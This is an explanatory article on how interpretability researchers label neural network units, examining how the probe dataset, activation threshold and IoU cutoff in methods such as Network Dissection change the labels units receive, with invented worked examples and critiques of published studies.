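# How the choice of probe dataset and activation threshold changes the labels given to neural network units

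## How does a unit in a neural network get a label?

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer contains many small units that turn an input into a number. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what happens inside the network, and one of their oldest methods is to label units by what they detect, such as dogs or snow. A researcher runs the trained network on a collection of images or texts, finds the inputs on which a unit produces its highest numbers, and picks a concept that those inputs share. The label therefore depends on the collection, the list of available concepts, and the cutoff above which a number counts as high, as well as on the network itself. Experiments on image networks and language models have found units whose labels change when only these settings change.

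### Units and activation maps

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" to mean any part of a network that produces one number per input and can have a meaning of its own. This number is the unit's activation. The simplest unit is a single neuron. A sparse autoencoder feature, which is a direction in the network's activity that a second network has learned to pick out, is also a unit.

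Most of the early work on labels concerned convolutional networks, which process images. A unit in such a network, also called a channel, applies one small filter at every position, producing a grid of numbers called an activation map for each image. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that much of this work examined, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer, and each produces a 13-by-13 map. If a unit responds to car wheels, its numbers are high where the wheels are and low over the sky and the road.

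People name units because a grid of numbers is hard to interpret by itself. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give an example of a useful name in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" or "hangar". One unit learned to respond to airplanes, although the training data contained no labels for objects. In a dataset the network had never seen, a cutoff on that unit's peak activation separated airplane pictures from pictures of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

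They then looked for the units the network relied on most to recognise ski resorts. The top four had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Forcing those four to output zero cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5% but hardly changed accuracy over all 365 scenes. The result reads as an explanation only because the units have labels, which suggest that the network recognises a ski resort by its snow, mountains, houses and trees.

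Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in open-weight language models to detect harmful text, selecting them partly by their written descriptions. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in finetuned models, a use that depends on accurate descriptions.

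For some years most researchers had given up on single neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the reasons, including that neurons activate on many unrelated inputs, that automated explanations often fit badly, and that explanations change with the dataset. Recent work has weakened the case against neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge model, given short descriptions of neurons in a current language model, predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text. But the objection about datasets applies to the labeling procedure as much as to the neurons.

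### Network Dissection and the Broden dataset

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure of the same name, developed at MIT, which made labelling systematic. Before that, people named units by eye. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported object detectors inside a network trained only on scenes, and relied on human raters to describe them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended account of the method, points out that human rating does not scale to networks with thousands of units.

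Network Dissection labels units by comparing image regions instead of using a human rater. It treats each unit as a program that marks a certain kind of thing in a picture, with the region where the unit is strongly active as the program's output. People have already labeled the same pictures by hand, pixel by pixel, as chair, grass, wood and so on. The unit gets the name of the concept whose hand-marked region best matches its own. The procedure needs no training and only runs the finished network forward on each image.

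A probe dataset is the set of inputs on which a researcher runs a trained network to label its units. Bau and colleagues built an image dataset for this purpose and called it Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". It merges five existing collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) reported in a conference talk that it contains 63,305 images. Its concepts fall into six categories.

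| Category | Source | Number of concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | generated automatically | 11 | 59,250 |

Together these make up the concept vocabulary, the set of names a unit can receive. The stated total is 1,197 classes, but the rows add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to two categories. For instance, "skyscraper" occurs in the published results as both an object and a scene.

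To produce the list of labels, the team merged synonyms across the five collections, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", removed 29 words they considered too general (such as "machine" for a car), and kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" is labeled cat, leg and black in Broden. Scene and texture labels cover the full image, while most others follow the outline of the thing they name.

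### From activations to a label

The first step is to run the network on every Broden image and collect each unit's activation maps. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each unit produces 169 numbers per image, or about 10.7 million across the dataset.

Next comes the activation threshold, the value above which the unit counts as active. Network Dissection sets it separately for each unit, at the value T for which

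P(activation > T) = 0.005

over all positions in all the maps. The unit is thus active at half a percent of positions, which in the AlexNet case is roughly 53,500 of the 10.7 million. The extended paper writes this fraction as tau. The rule fixes how much of the dataset counts as active and leaves the strength open: a unit with large activations and a unit with small ones both end up active over the same share of Broden, each with its own T.

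The maps are much coarser than the photographs, so the procedure enlarges each map to the size of the hand-marked image by bilinear interpolation, which smoothly fills in values between the known grid points. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a lighter version of the code, uses a faster enlarging function, and its developers note that its results differ slightly from the original ones because of this.

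The activation mask consists of every pixel in the enlarged map whose value is at least T. Within the mask, a pixel just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it.

The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union, or IoU. Write M(x) for the unit's mask on image x and L(x) for the pixels of x that carry the concept's label. Then

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

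The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. A score of 1 means that the regions coincide exactly, and 0 means that they share no pixels. Both counts are summed over all the images before dividing, so the score describes the whole dataset rather than averaging the scores of single images.

The sums include only images that have at least one label from the same category as the concept, because Broden's sources labeled different kinds of things. A close-up of cloth from the texture collection has no object labels, so nobody can tell from the annotations whether a unit that fires on it has wrongly detected a horse. The procedure leaves such an image out for "horse", an object, but includes it for "woven", a texture.

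A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a unit has the following mask on three photographs with object labels, with all areas in pixels:

| Image | Mask | Horse | Mask and horse | Mask or horse | Grass | Mask and grass | Mask or grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 8 | 22 | 50 | 2 | 58 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
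| Sum | 16 | 35 | 8 | 43 | 120 | 8 | 128 |

The IoU is 8/43, or about 0.19, for "horse" and 8/128, or about 0.06, for "grass". The unit's mask shares eight pixels with each concept, but it misses far more grass pixels than horse pixels. If a fourth image, a piece of cloth with only a texture label, had four mask pixels, the "horse" score would stay at 8/43. Without the restriction, it would fall to 8/47.

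Network Dissection scores a unit against every concept and counts it as a detector of a concept only if the score exceeds the IoU cutoff of 0.04. If several concepts pass, it labels the unit with the highest-scoring one. The invented unit passes for both horse and grass, but its score for horse is higher, so its label is "horse".

Even units that respond very selectively rarely score high, which partly explains the seemingly lenient cutoff of 0.04. A mask that covers half a percent of the dataset cannot fill a concept that covers much more. Bau and colleagues do not derive the 0.04 figure. They report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors in every network but leave the ranking of the networks stable. This is reassuring for comparisons between networks, but whether an individual unit counts as a detector can still depend on the cutoff.

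For one layer of 256 units, MIT CSAIL lists 102 units above the cutoff, covering 64 concepts. The highest-scoring is a "car" unit at 0.19, and only 16 of the 102 reach 0.10. Every unit has some best-scoring concept, so the list continues below the cutoff, where the labels should not be taken seriously, and ends with units for "horse" and "sofa" at 0.01.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This suggests that single units match human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do, at least with this dataset and these settings. The experiment did not test whether a particular unit would keep its label under other settings.

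### Reading top-activating examples

Researchers far more often use a simpler method that predates Network Dissection. They sort a dataset by a unit's activation and look for what the top few inputs have in common. A person, or nowadays a language model, then writes whatever phrase seems to fit, without needing hand-marked pixels or a fixed vocabulary.

The MIT group used such descriptions as the baseline for their method. Three raters had looked at the image patches that most strongly activated a unit, and each had written a short phrase with a confidence score. Zhou and colleagues kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one where the raters disagreed, and had other people confirm that it made sense. They then showed new raters the top patches with either the human phrase or the Network Dissection label, without revealing its source, and asked whether it described most of the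 patches. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters approved the human phrases 91% of the time and the automatic labels 71% of the time, compared with 82% and 37% in the first layer.

This comparison favours the human phrases somewhat. The raters judged both kinds of label against top patches, which the people who wrote the human phrases had also seen, whereas the automatic label had to fit half a percent of all positions. Some of the disagreements also look more like two descriptions of one pattern than like errors. People wrote "horizontal lines" for a unit that Network Dissection labelled "crosswalk", and "windows" for one that it labelled with the texture "chequered".

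Labeling a unit from its top examples applies a very strict threshold. Ten images from a dataset of Broden's size are the top 0.016% of it, and every image below the tenth is treated as if the unit had not activated on it. Oikarinen and colleagues formalize the practice this way, with a function that sets the highest activations to 1 and the rest to 0. A description is then usually scored by the share of those top inputs that contain the concept. Unlike IoU, this score ignores inputs that contain the concept but fall outside the top group. In their example, a dataset has six animal pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), and a "pets" neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three active pictures, so both score 1. IoU also counts the three animals on which the neuron was inactive, so it gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5.

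In language models, the top examples are passages of text. Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons using top-activating passages, automated descriptions, and estimates of each neuron's contribution to the model's output, and they left much of the selection to an AI agent. Someone must still decide how far down the list of passages to read. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, and notes that the figure varies with the threshold for weak activations.

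### The choices behind a label

None of the settings in Network Dissection is forced. When Bau and colleagues updated the method in 2020, they changed several of them. Anyone who labels a unit in this way has to decide:

- which inputs to run the network on, that is, the probe dataset. In 2017 it was Broden. In 2020, for the scene classifier, it was a set of held-out validation images.
- which names are available. The concept vocabulary grew from Broden's 1,197 classes to 1,825, and a segmentation model took over the marking of pixels from human annotators. A person who reads top examples can write any phrase at all.
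- which quantile of activations counts as active: the top 0.5% in 2017, the top 1% in 2020, perhaps the top ten or fifteen inputs for a human reader.
- how to score the match between activity and concept. Both versions of Network Dissection use IoU, while readers of top examples in effect ask only how many of those examples fit.
- what score is good enough. The IoU cutoff stayed at 0.04.
- how many labels a unit may have. Network Dissection keeps the best one, even when others pass the cutoff.

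## Does moving the activation threshold change the label?

Moving the activation threshold can change a unit's label. A strict threshold more often gives units the names of small, specific things such as horses, while a loose one more often gives them the names of colours, textures and other things that fill much of the dataset. Some of this shift comes from the arithmetic alone and would occur even in a unit that responded to the same thing at every strength, which makes the experiments harder to interpret.

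### How the size of the mask limits the score

Suppose that the activation mask covers a share a of all the pixels in a dataset and a concept covers a share b. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and their combined area cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

IoU ≤ min(a, b) / max(a, b)

A perfect score is possible only when the mask and the concept are equally large. This bound is well known in searches for near-duplicate documents, where the usual measure, Jaccard similarity, is the same as IoU. *A Method for Finding Similar Documents Relying on Adding Repetition of Symbols* (2017) gives the example of a string of 9 symbols and a required similarity of 0.9. No string longer than 10 symbols can match it, so the program can skip all longer ones. Feng, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Candidate-Free R-S Set Similarity Join Algorithm*, call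 this technique length filtering.

In Network Dissection, tau is the share of positions at which a unit counts as active, so choosing tau also means, in practice, choosing how large a concept must be to score well.

An invented example shows how far this can go. A dataset has 1,000,000 pixels, of which 6,000 show a horse and 80,000 are brown. One unit has the following masks at two settings of tau:

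| | tau = 0.005 | tau = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the mask | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Mask pixels on a horse | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| IoU for "horse" | 2,000 / 9,000 = 0.22 | 4,500 / 41,500 = 0.11 |
| Mask pixels on brown | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| IoU for "brown" | 4,000 / 81,000 = 0.05 | 24,000 / 96,000 = 0.25 |

The label flips from "horse" to "brown", although the network, the images and the concept vocabulary are the same.

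The unit responds to horses even when it is not strongly active. At the loose setting, its mask covers three quarters of all horse pixels, compared with one third at the strict setting. Horse pixels make up 11% of the loose mask and 0.6% of the full dataset, so they are about 19 times as common inside the mask. Brown pixels make up 60% of the mask and 8% of the dataset, so they are only 7.5 times as common. By this measure, "horse" is the better label at both settings. It loses on IoU at the loose setting because the mask has 40,000 pixels and the dataset has only 6,000 horse pixels, which keeps the IoU low wherever the mask falls. From the strict setting to the loose one, the highest possible IoU drops from 0.83 to 0.15 for "horse" and rises from 0.06 to 0.50 for "brown".

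A looser threshold also raises the score a unit can get by chance. A mask placed at random would overlap the concept on about a fraction ab of the dataset, for an IoU of about ab / (a + b − ab). The next table gives the highest possible score for the two invented concepts at a wider range of settings, and the score "brown" would get from a random mask.

| tau | Highest possible IoU, "horse" | Highest possible IoU, "brown" | IoU of a random mask, "brown" |
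|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

At a tau of 0.1 or more, a random mask would pass Network Dissection's IoU cutoff of 0.04 as a detector of brown. At 0.2 or more, a unit that fired on every horse pixel would fail the cutoff for horses, and it would be labeled "brown" if the rest of its mask fell at random.

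IoU is still a reasonable score for a given mask. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by removing half of a concept's labels, or adding extra ones, and checking whether the score fell. IoU was one of five that passed both checks, which shows that it penalises a concept for being too narrow or too broad for the mask. But "horse" is too narrow for the loose mask and "brown" is too broad for the strict one, and IoU doesn't help choose between the masks.

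### What happened when researchers moved the threshold

Zhou and colleagues, who invented Network Dissection, varied tau from 0.0025 to 0.04 for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Below 0.005, they found fewer object labels because the small masks missed some objects. Above 0.005, more units got labels for generic concepts such as colours and textures.

Plots of the IoU for every concept that ranked first at some threshold show how the labels of two units changed. At strict thresholds, one unit responded to paintings and the other to horses. At loose thresholds, "brown" was the best label for both. Someone who saw only the loose-threshold labels would have thought both units detected the same thing.

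Zhou and colleagues say they used 0.005 because a tight threshold brings out the fine-grained concepts to which a unit is sensitive. That is sensible if the goal is to find fine-grained concepts, but it does not make "painting" a truer description of the unit than "brown", since they chose the threshold partly for the kind of label it produces. They call the two units typical but do not report how many of the layer's 256 units kept their label throughout the sweep, so the experiment shows that labels can change with the threshold but not how often they do.

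The value of 0.005 then became a convention. *Net2Vec* (2018), a study of how networks spread concepts over several units, adopted it explicitly to match the earlier work. Its masks still differ slightly from the earlier ones because it applied the threshold before enlarging the activation maps rather than afterwards.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, tested a much wider range of thresholds. They labelled 100 random units with Compositional Explanations, a method by Mu and Andreas. It extends Network Dissection from single concepts to short logical formulas, such as "black or blue or grey". They first counted only the top 0.5% of activations as active, then the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and recorded which categories the labels came from at each setting. They then repeated this from the other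 end, starting with the weakest activations above zero and adding stronger ones.

As the range of strong activations widened, colour labels became more common and object labels less common. La Rosa's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which describes the experiment again for units of a ResNet18, reports that scene labels also became less common. The weakest activations gave a different mix of label categories from the strongest, even when the two ranges covered equal shares of the data.

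### Is it only a matter of size?

La Rosa and colleagues think the change in labels is better explained by neurons recognising different concepts at different levels of activation than by larger masks favouring larger concepts. They argue that a lower threshold also increases the overlap with small concepts, and that the IoU of a small concept approaches 1 faster than that of a large one, so size should leave the mix of categories about the same on average. They add that colours and objects have similar average areas, yet their shares of the labels change in opposite directions.

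The bound shows that the argument about size is wrong. A growing mask does cover a small concept completely sooner than a large one, so the share of the concept inside the mask approaches 1, but the IoU does not, because mask pixels outside the concept lower it. Once the mask is larger than the concept, each added pixel reduces the highest possible IoU. For the invented horse, that maximum is 0.01 when half the dataset counts as active.

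Comparing average areas does not help either, because IoU adds up pixels over all the images and so depends on how much of the whole dataset a concept covers. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of all pixels. Several hundred objects cannot each cover that much. By Zhou and colleagues' counts for Broden, the average colour occurs in about 120 times as many images as the average object. Even if both filled the same area of each image they occur in, the colour would have about 120 times as many pixels in total. La Rosa and colleagues used only part of Broden for their main experiments, so their exact ratio will differ, but hardly enough to matter.

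The average scene label in Broden occurs in just 38 images, so it is a small concept under IoU, which is computed over the whole dataset, even though a scene such as "kitchen" fills its whole image. The thesis reports that scene labels became less common as the range of strong activations grew, as the bound would lead one to expect. If the area within each image were decisive, scenes should have benefited most from a looser threshold.

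So the shift towards colours is poor evidence that units detect different things at different activation strengths. The claim may still be true, and the same work contains better evidence for it.

Part of the change in labels comes from the difference between weak and strong activations. When two masks are the same size, the bound is the same for both, so a different mix of labels must come from where the masks fall. This finding is modest, since any unit that responds to anything will have its strong and weak activations in different places, but it is about the units rather than the score.

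La Rosa and colleagues also used a standard clustering method to sort each unit's activations above zero into five groups of similar strength, and labelled each group separately with a formula of up to three concepts. In a ResNet18, labels for the weakest group had an average IoU of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. Despite their higher scores, the weakest group's labels were mostly combinations of colours, sometimes with a general concept such as "sky", and the same few recurred across many units.

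To find out why, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose units have not learned any concepts. All five groups got labels of this kind. They therefore call these default labels, because the method converges to them when activations are random, and describe the activations behind them as unspecialised. In a sample of 128 units from the trained ResNet18, 93% of the weakest groups and 37% of the second-weakest had default labels, compared with 1% or less of the three stronger groups.

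The untrained network control separates the two explanations better than the threshold sweep does. It confirms that a colour label at a low threshold, even one with a high IoU, may reflect nothing the unit has learned. It also suggests that the middle groups' labels do not come from size alone, since an untrained network does not produce them. In those groups the team often saw what they call progressive specialisation, with weaker activations matching general things such as buildings or sky and stronger ones matching more specific objects. One neuron responded to streets at every strength, but in narrower contexts as activation increased. Another received the labels "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" at different strengths.

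La Rosa and colleagues judged from the labels that about 85% of the 128 units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, though they call this judgement subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they considered only the strongest activations. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a unit with five formulas has more chances to include an unrelated concept than a unit with one.

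Language models offer some support that does not depend on pixel areas. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined individual neurons' activations for texts about different concepts. The activations for each concept roughly formed a bell curve, and these curves overlapped little in the neurons most relevant to the concepts. Texts from the bottom, middle and top of a neuron's range also differed in meaning. This evidence is qualitative and comes from selected examples. However, some neurons respond to several concepts with completely overlapping activations, so no threshold would separate those concepts.

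A sweep using a score that removes the effect of size is still missing. La Rosa and colleagues describe a variant of IoU that subtracts the overlap expected by chance, which earlier work had used to reduce the number of scene labels, but their own sweep ranks labels by ordinary IoU. In the invented example, 35,000 pixels enter the mask between the two settings. Of these, 2,500 show a horse, about 12 times the rate in the dataset, and 20,000 are brown, about 7 times the rate. A score based on these ratios would keep the label "horse" for the weaker activations too. If real units still switched labels under such a score, the case for different concepts at different activation strengths would be much stronger.

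### What the IoU cutoff changes

Unlike the activation threshold, the IoU cutoff only determines whether a unit has a label at all. It is applied after the concepts have been ranked, so moving it cannot change a unit's label from "horse" to "brown".

Zhou and colleagues found that the cutoff matters little when comparing networks, and later work with other data and methods broadly agrees. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applied the 0.04 cutoff to networks that read chest X-rays. It focuses on the comparison between models because the number of units that pass depends on the cutoff. *Concept-Monitor* (2023), which follows units during training and scores them with a different method, redrew its charts for several cutoffs. Later layers were more interpretable each time, although a high enough cutoff left no interpretable neurons. The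 paper also warns that each scoring method needs its own cutoff.

These checks support claims about whole networks and layers, but they do not cover tau. La Rosa and colleagues warn that a network may look uninterpretable at the usual strict activation threshold and interpretable at lower activations, or the reverse. A ranking that is stable under one kind of cutoff may therefore not be stable under the other.

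*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also criticizes the IoU cutoff of 0.04, calling it surprisingly low, and says Bau and colleagues do not explain it. It notes that even the best examples they show reach an IoU of only 0.30, and that only a small fraction of units pass the cutoff in ResNet, the network they rank as most interpretable.

The objection is fair about the missing explanation, but the bound shows that 0.04 is not low for every concept. With the strict mask of the invented example, a unit passes as a horse detector if about 8% of its mask lies on horses, but it needs about 65% of its mask on brown to pass as a brown detector. The same cutoff is therefore lenient for small concepts and demanding for large ones, and how strict it is for each changes with tau. Raising the cutoff to 0.10 would make it impossible for "brown" to pass at a tau of 0.005,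 however well the unit detected it.

This is also a reason to be cautious about applying the value to other data. The chest X-ray study took its concepts from boxes marking eight kinds of disease, and it averaged the IoU over images instead of adding up the pixels first. A score of 0.04 may not mean the same there as in Broden.

### When the label stays but becomes more exclusive

Some researchers fix the label and then vary the threshold to see how reliably an active unit indicates its concept. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) did this for a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. The neurons it studied are in a late layer and produce one number per image, so the threshold selects whole images rather than pixel masks.

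The labels came from a method that Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. For each of 64 neurons, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its highest recorded value, and those that activated it to at most 20%. A reasoning program then searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for one that fitted the first group but not the second. To check each label, they downloaded new pictures of the concept from Google Images and accepted the label if at least 80% of them, a cutoff they call "somewhat arbitrary", activated the neuron at all.

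Neuron 62 got the label "buffet", and 83.6% of the new buffet pictures activated it. The error-margin study then measured how often pictures without a buffet activated it, using four cutoffs set as shares of the neuron's highest value. It measured this on pictures from Google and separately on photographs from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes.

| Cutoff, as a share of the highest value | Non-buffet images above it, Google | Non-buffet images above it, ADE20K |
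|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| 20% | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| 40% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

If any activation counts, about a third of all pictures without a buffet activate the "buffet" neuron. At 60% of the maximum, fewer than one in a hundred of the Google pictures without a buffet do. The rate starts higher for some other neurons. The one labelled "central reservation", the strip between two carriageways, was active on 85% of the Google pictures that did not show one when any activation counted, and on 2.9% at the highest cutoff. Raising the cutoff to its highest value leaves the label unchanged but makes the neuron look like a specialised detector.

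The share of buffet pictures that activate the neuron is given only for a cutoff of zero. Raising the cutoff can exclude buffets as well as false cases, so we can't tell how many buffets the neuron misses at 60%, where it appears to respond only to buffets.

The study also misinterprets the 12.4%, which is the share of non-buffet pictures that activate the neuron above the 20% cutoff. It concludes that a buffet detection at that cutoff is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, but the share of detections that are false also depends on the base rate, meaning how common buffets are in the dataset. Suppose that 10 pictures in 1,000 show a buffet. Even if all ten pass the 20% cutoff, so do about 123 of the other 990, and more than nine in ten detections are false. At the 60% cutoff, about eight of the others pass, so close to half of the detections would be false even if all ten buffet pictures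 passed.

Setting the threshold as a share of the maximum activation is still a judgement, just as choosing a quantile is, and it makes the threshold depend on the single input that produced the highest value. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) used such thresholds for the neurons of a sound classifier, and describes them as heuristic choices for obtaining strong associations between neurons and concepts. Like the method of Dalal and colleagues, its method ignores inputs between the upper and lower thresholds when searching for a label. This sharpens the contrast between high and low activations, but it discards the middle range, where a unit's label might have been different.

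### Is any threshold the correct one?

The top half percent of activations has no special role in the network. The next layer receives each activation multiplied by a weight, whether it is large or small. The most natural threshold is zero, at least in networks whose units cannot go below it, because a unit at zero passes nothing on. But at that threshold, the "buffet" neuron responds to a third of everything else, and labels chosen by IoU tend to be colours.

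La Rosa and colleagues tested which activations the network relies on by removing one range at a time from the last layer and counting how often the predicted scene changed. Removing the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions. Removing each of the five groups in turn, from weakest to strongest, changed 9.7%, 12.9%, 12.3%, 11.6% and 13.8%. They conclude that the whole range influences the decision, and the figures support this. A label based only on the strongest activations therefore leaves out much of what the unit contributes.

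The same figures also partly justify the strict threshold. The strongest group contains the top half percent, and removing the whole group changed only slightly more predictions than removing the top half percent alone. If one has to describe a unit by a small part of its activity, the strongest part is a reasonable choice.

The right threshold depends on what the label is for. A strict threshold suits someone who wants to know what activates a unit most strongly, for instance to find the few units most specific to horses. Someone who wants to know what is usually in the picture when a unit is active needs to include weaker activations and compare the result with chance, so that large concepts are not favored just for their size. Someone who wants to use the unit as an alarm needs to set the threshold at the level that will trigger the alarm, and count both false alarms and missed cases there.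 The horse unit in the invented example could reasonably be labeled "horse" for the first purpose and "often brown things, horses especially" for the second, so a reader needs to know the threshold to use the label "horse". Even a stated tau of 0.005 fixes only a share of the dataset, so the corresponding activation value can change when the images change.

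## Does a different image dataset change the label?

Using a different image dataset changes many units' labels. In the main experiment on this question, about half of the labelled units in a scene classifier got an unrelated label from the second dataset. Switching datasets simultaneously changes the available labels, how common each concept is, what appears next to it, and the activation value at which a unit counts as active.

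### One network, two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They observe that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely for having concept labels, and that most use Broden because few datasets have them. The team instead used two of Broden's component collections, ADE20k and Pascal, as separate probe datasets. ADE20k has 19,733 images of scenes such as streets and kitchens. Pascal has 10,103 images from a competition in recognising everyday objects such as buses, dogs and bottles. Both have labels for objects and their parts.

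The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into the 365 scene categories of Places365. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the lighter version of Network Dissection on its penultimate layer, once with each probe dataset, and 123 units passed the IoU cutoff of 0.04 both times. They report in the main text that 60 of these units (49%) got very different labels, but they count 69 (56%) in the appendix and do not explain why the counts differ.

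The count involves some judgement. According to the list in the appendix, 24 units got the same word twice, 30 got two words that the team considered similar, and 69 got unrelated words. Some of the similar pairs are synonyms, such as "plane" and "airplane", but others are only loosely related, such as "crosswalk" and "road" or "person" and "hair". Yet the team counted "car" and "bus" as very different. Judging a few such pairs differently would change 69 to 60.

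These are some of the units, with their scores:

| Unit | Label with ADE20k | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU | The team's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 | same |
| 445 | car | 0.201 | car | 0.093 | same |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 | similar |
| 435 | runway | 0.072 | airplane | 0.189 | similar |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 | different |
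| 185 | chair | 0.077 | horse | 0.153 | different |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 | different |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 | different |

A label could change even when the unit's score was high. Unit 446 has the third-highest ADE20k score of all 123 units, but its label changed from "pool table" to "TV monitor" with Pascal. The seven units labeled "pool table" with ADE20k each got a different label with Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV monitor. Someone who read only the ADE20k labels would conclude that this layer has seven pool-table detectors.

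Ramaswamy and colleagues saw similar changes when they explained whole classes instead of units. They fitted a simple model that predicts the network's output from the concepts present in a picture, then looked at which concepts had the largest weights. For "hockey arena", ADE20k gave grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while Pascal gave plaything and road. "Dog" was among the top concepts for "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

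The figure of 60 or 69 out of 123 excludes 389 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18, because they failed the cutoff on at least one of the datasets. A unit that passed with ADE20k and failed with Pascal lost its label, which is also a kind of instability, but the figure does not include it. Among all units with a label on either dataset, the share that kept the same or a similar label is probably lower than 54 in 123.

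Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the result also rests on one network and one pair of datasets. Two later studies are relevant, though neither repeats the unit-by-unit comparison. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that researchers still often overlook the influence of probe datasets, but their stability test resamples a single dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, changed other parts of the procedure, and their results help separate the causes of label changes.

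### Could each unit detect both things?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the labels changed because the units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Unit 239, for example, might respond to both pool tables and horses, with each dataset revealing only one of them. The researchers took the 69 units whose two labels were very different and scored each label on the other dataset as well. Both concepts passed the cutoff of 0.04 on the same dataset in only seven cases. One of these was unit 383, which scored 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain" on ADE20k and was labeled "curtain" with Pascal. The researchers concluded that polysemantic units do not explain the changes.

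The check rules out near-ties as the usual reason labels change. Listing every concept that passes the cutoff, instead of only the best one, could solve the problem for units like unit 383, but it would not help for most of the 69. Unit 239, for example, scored 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k, far below the cutoff, and 0.0 for "pool table" on Pascal.

But the check does not show that these units respond to only one kind of thing, partly because some names do not match across the datasets. Six Pascal labels (bus, tvmonitor, airplane, train, pottedplant and motorbike) account for 30 of the 69 units, and all 30 scored exactly 0.0 for their Pascal label on ADE20k. Two of them had the label "car" with ADE20k, and it is hard to believe that a unit active on cars was never active on a bus. Other ADE20k labels in the same list include "autobus", "plane", "railroad train" and "plant", so the zeros probably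 mean that ADE20k has no label spelled "bus". Broden merges synonyms from its sources, but this comparison evidently kept some of them apart. The half of the check that scored Pascal labels on ADE20k therefore could not have come out positive for these 30 units.

The spelling does not explain why the labels changed. "Autobus" was available with ADE20k, and unit 257 would have received that label if it had scored higher than "tent". So the unit's label did move away from buses on ADE20k, but the published scores don't show how much lower "autobus" scored.

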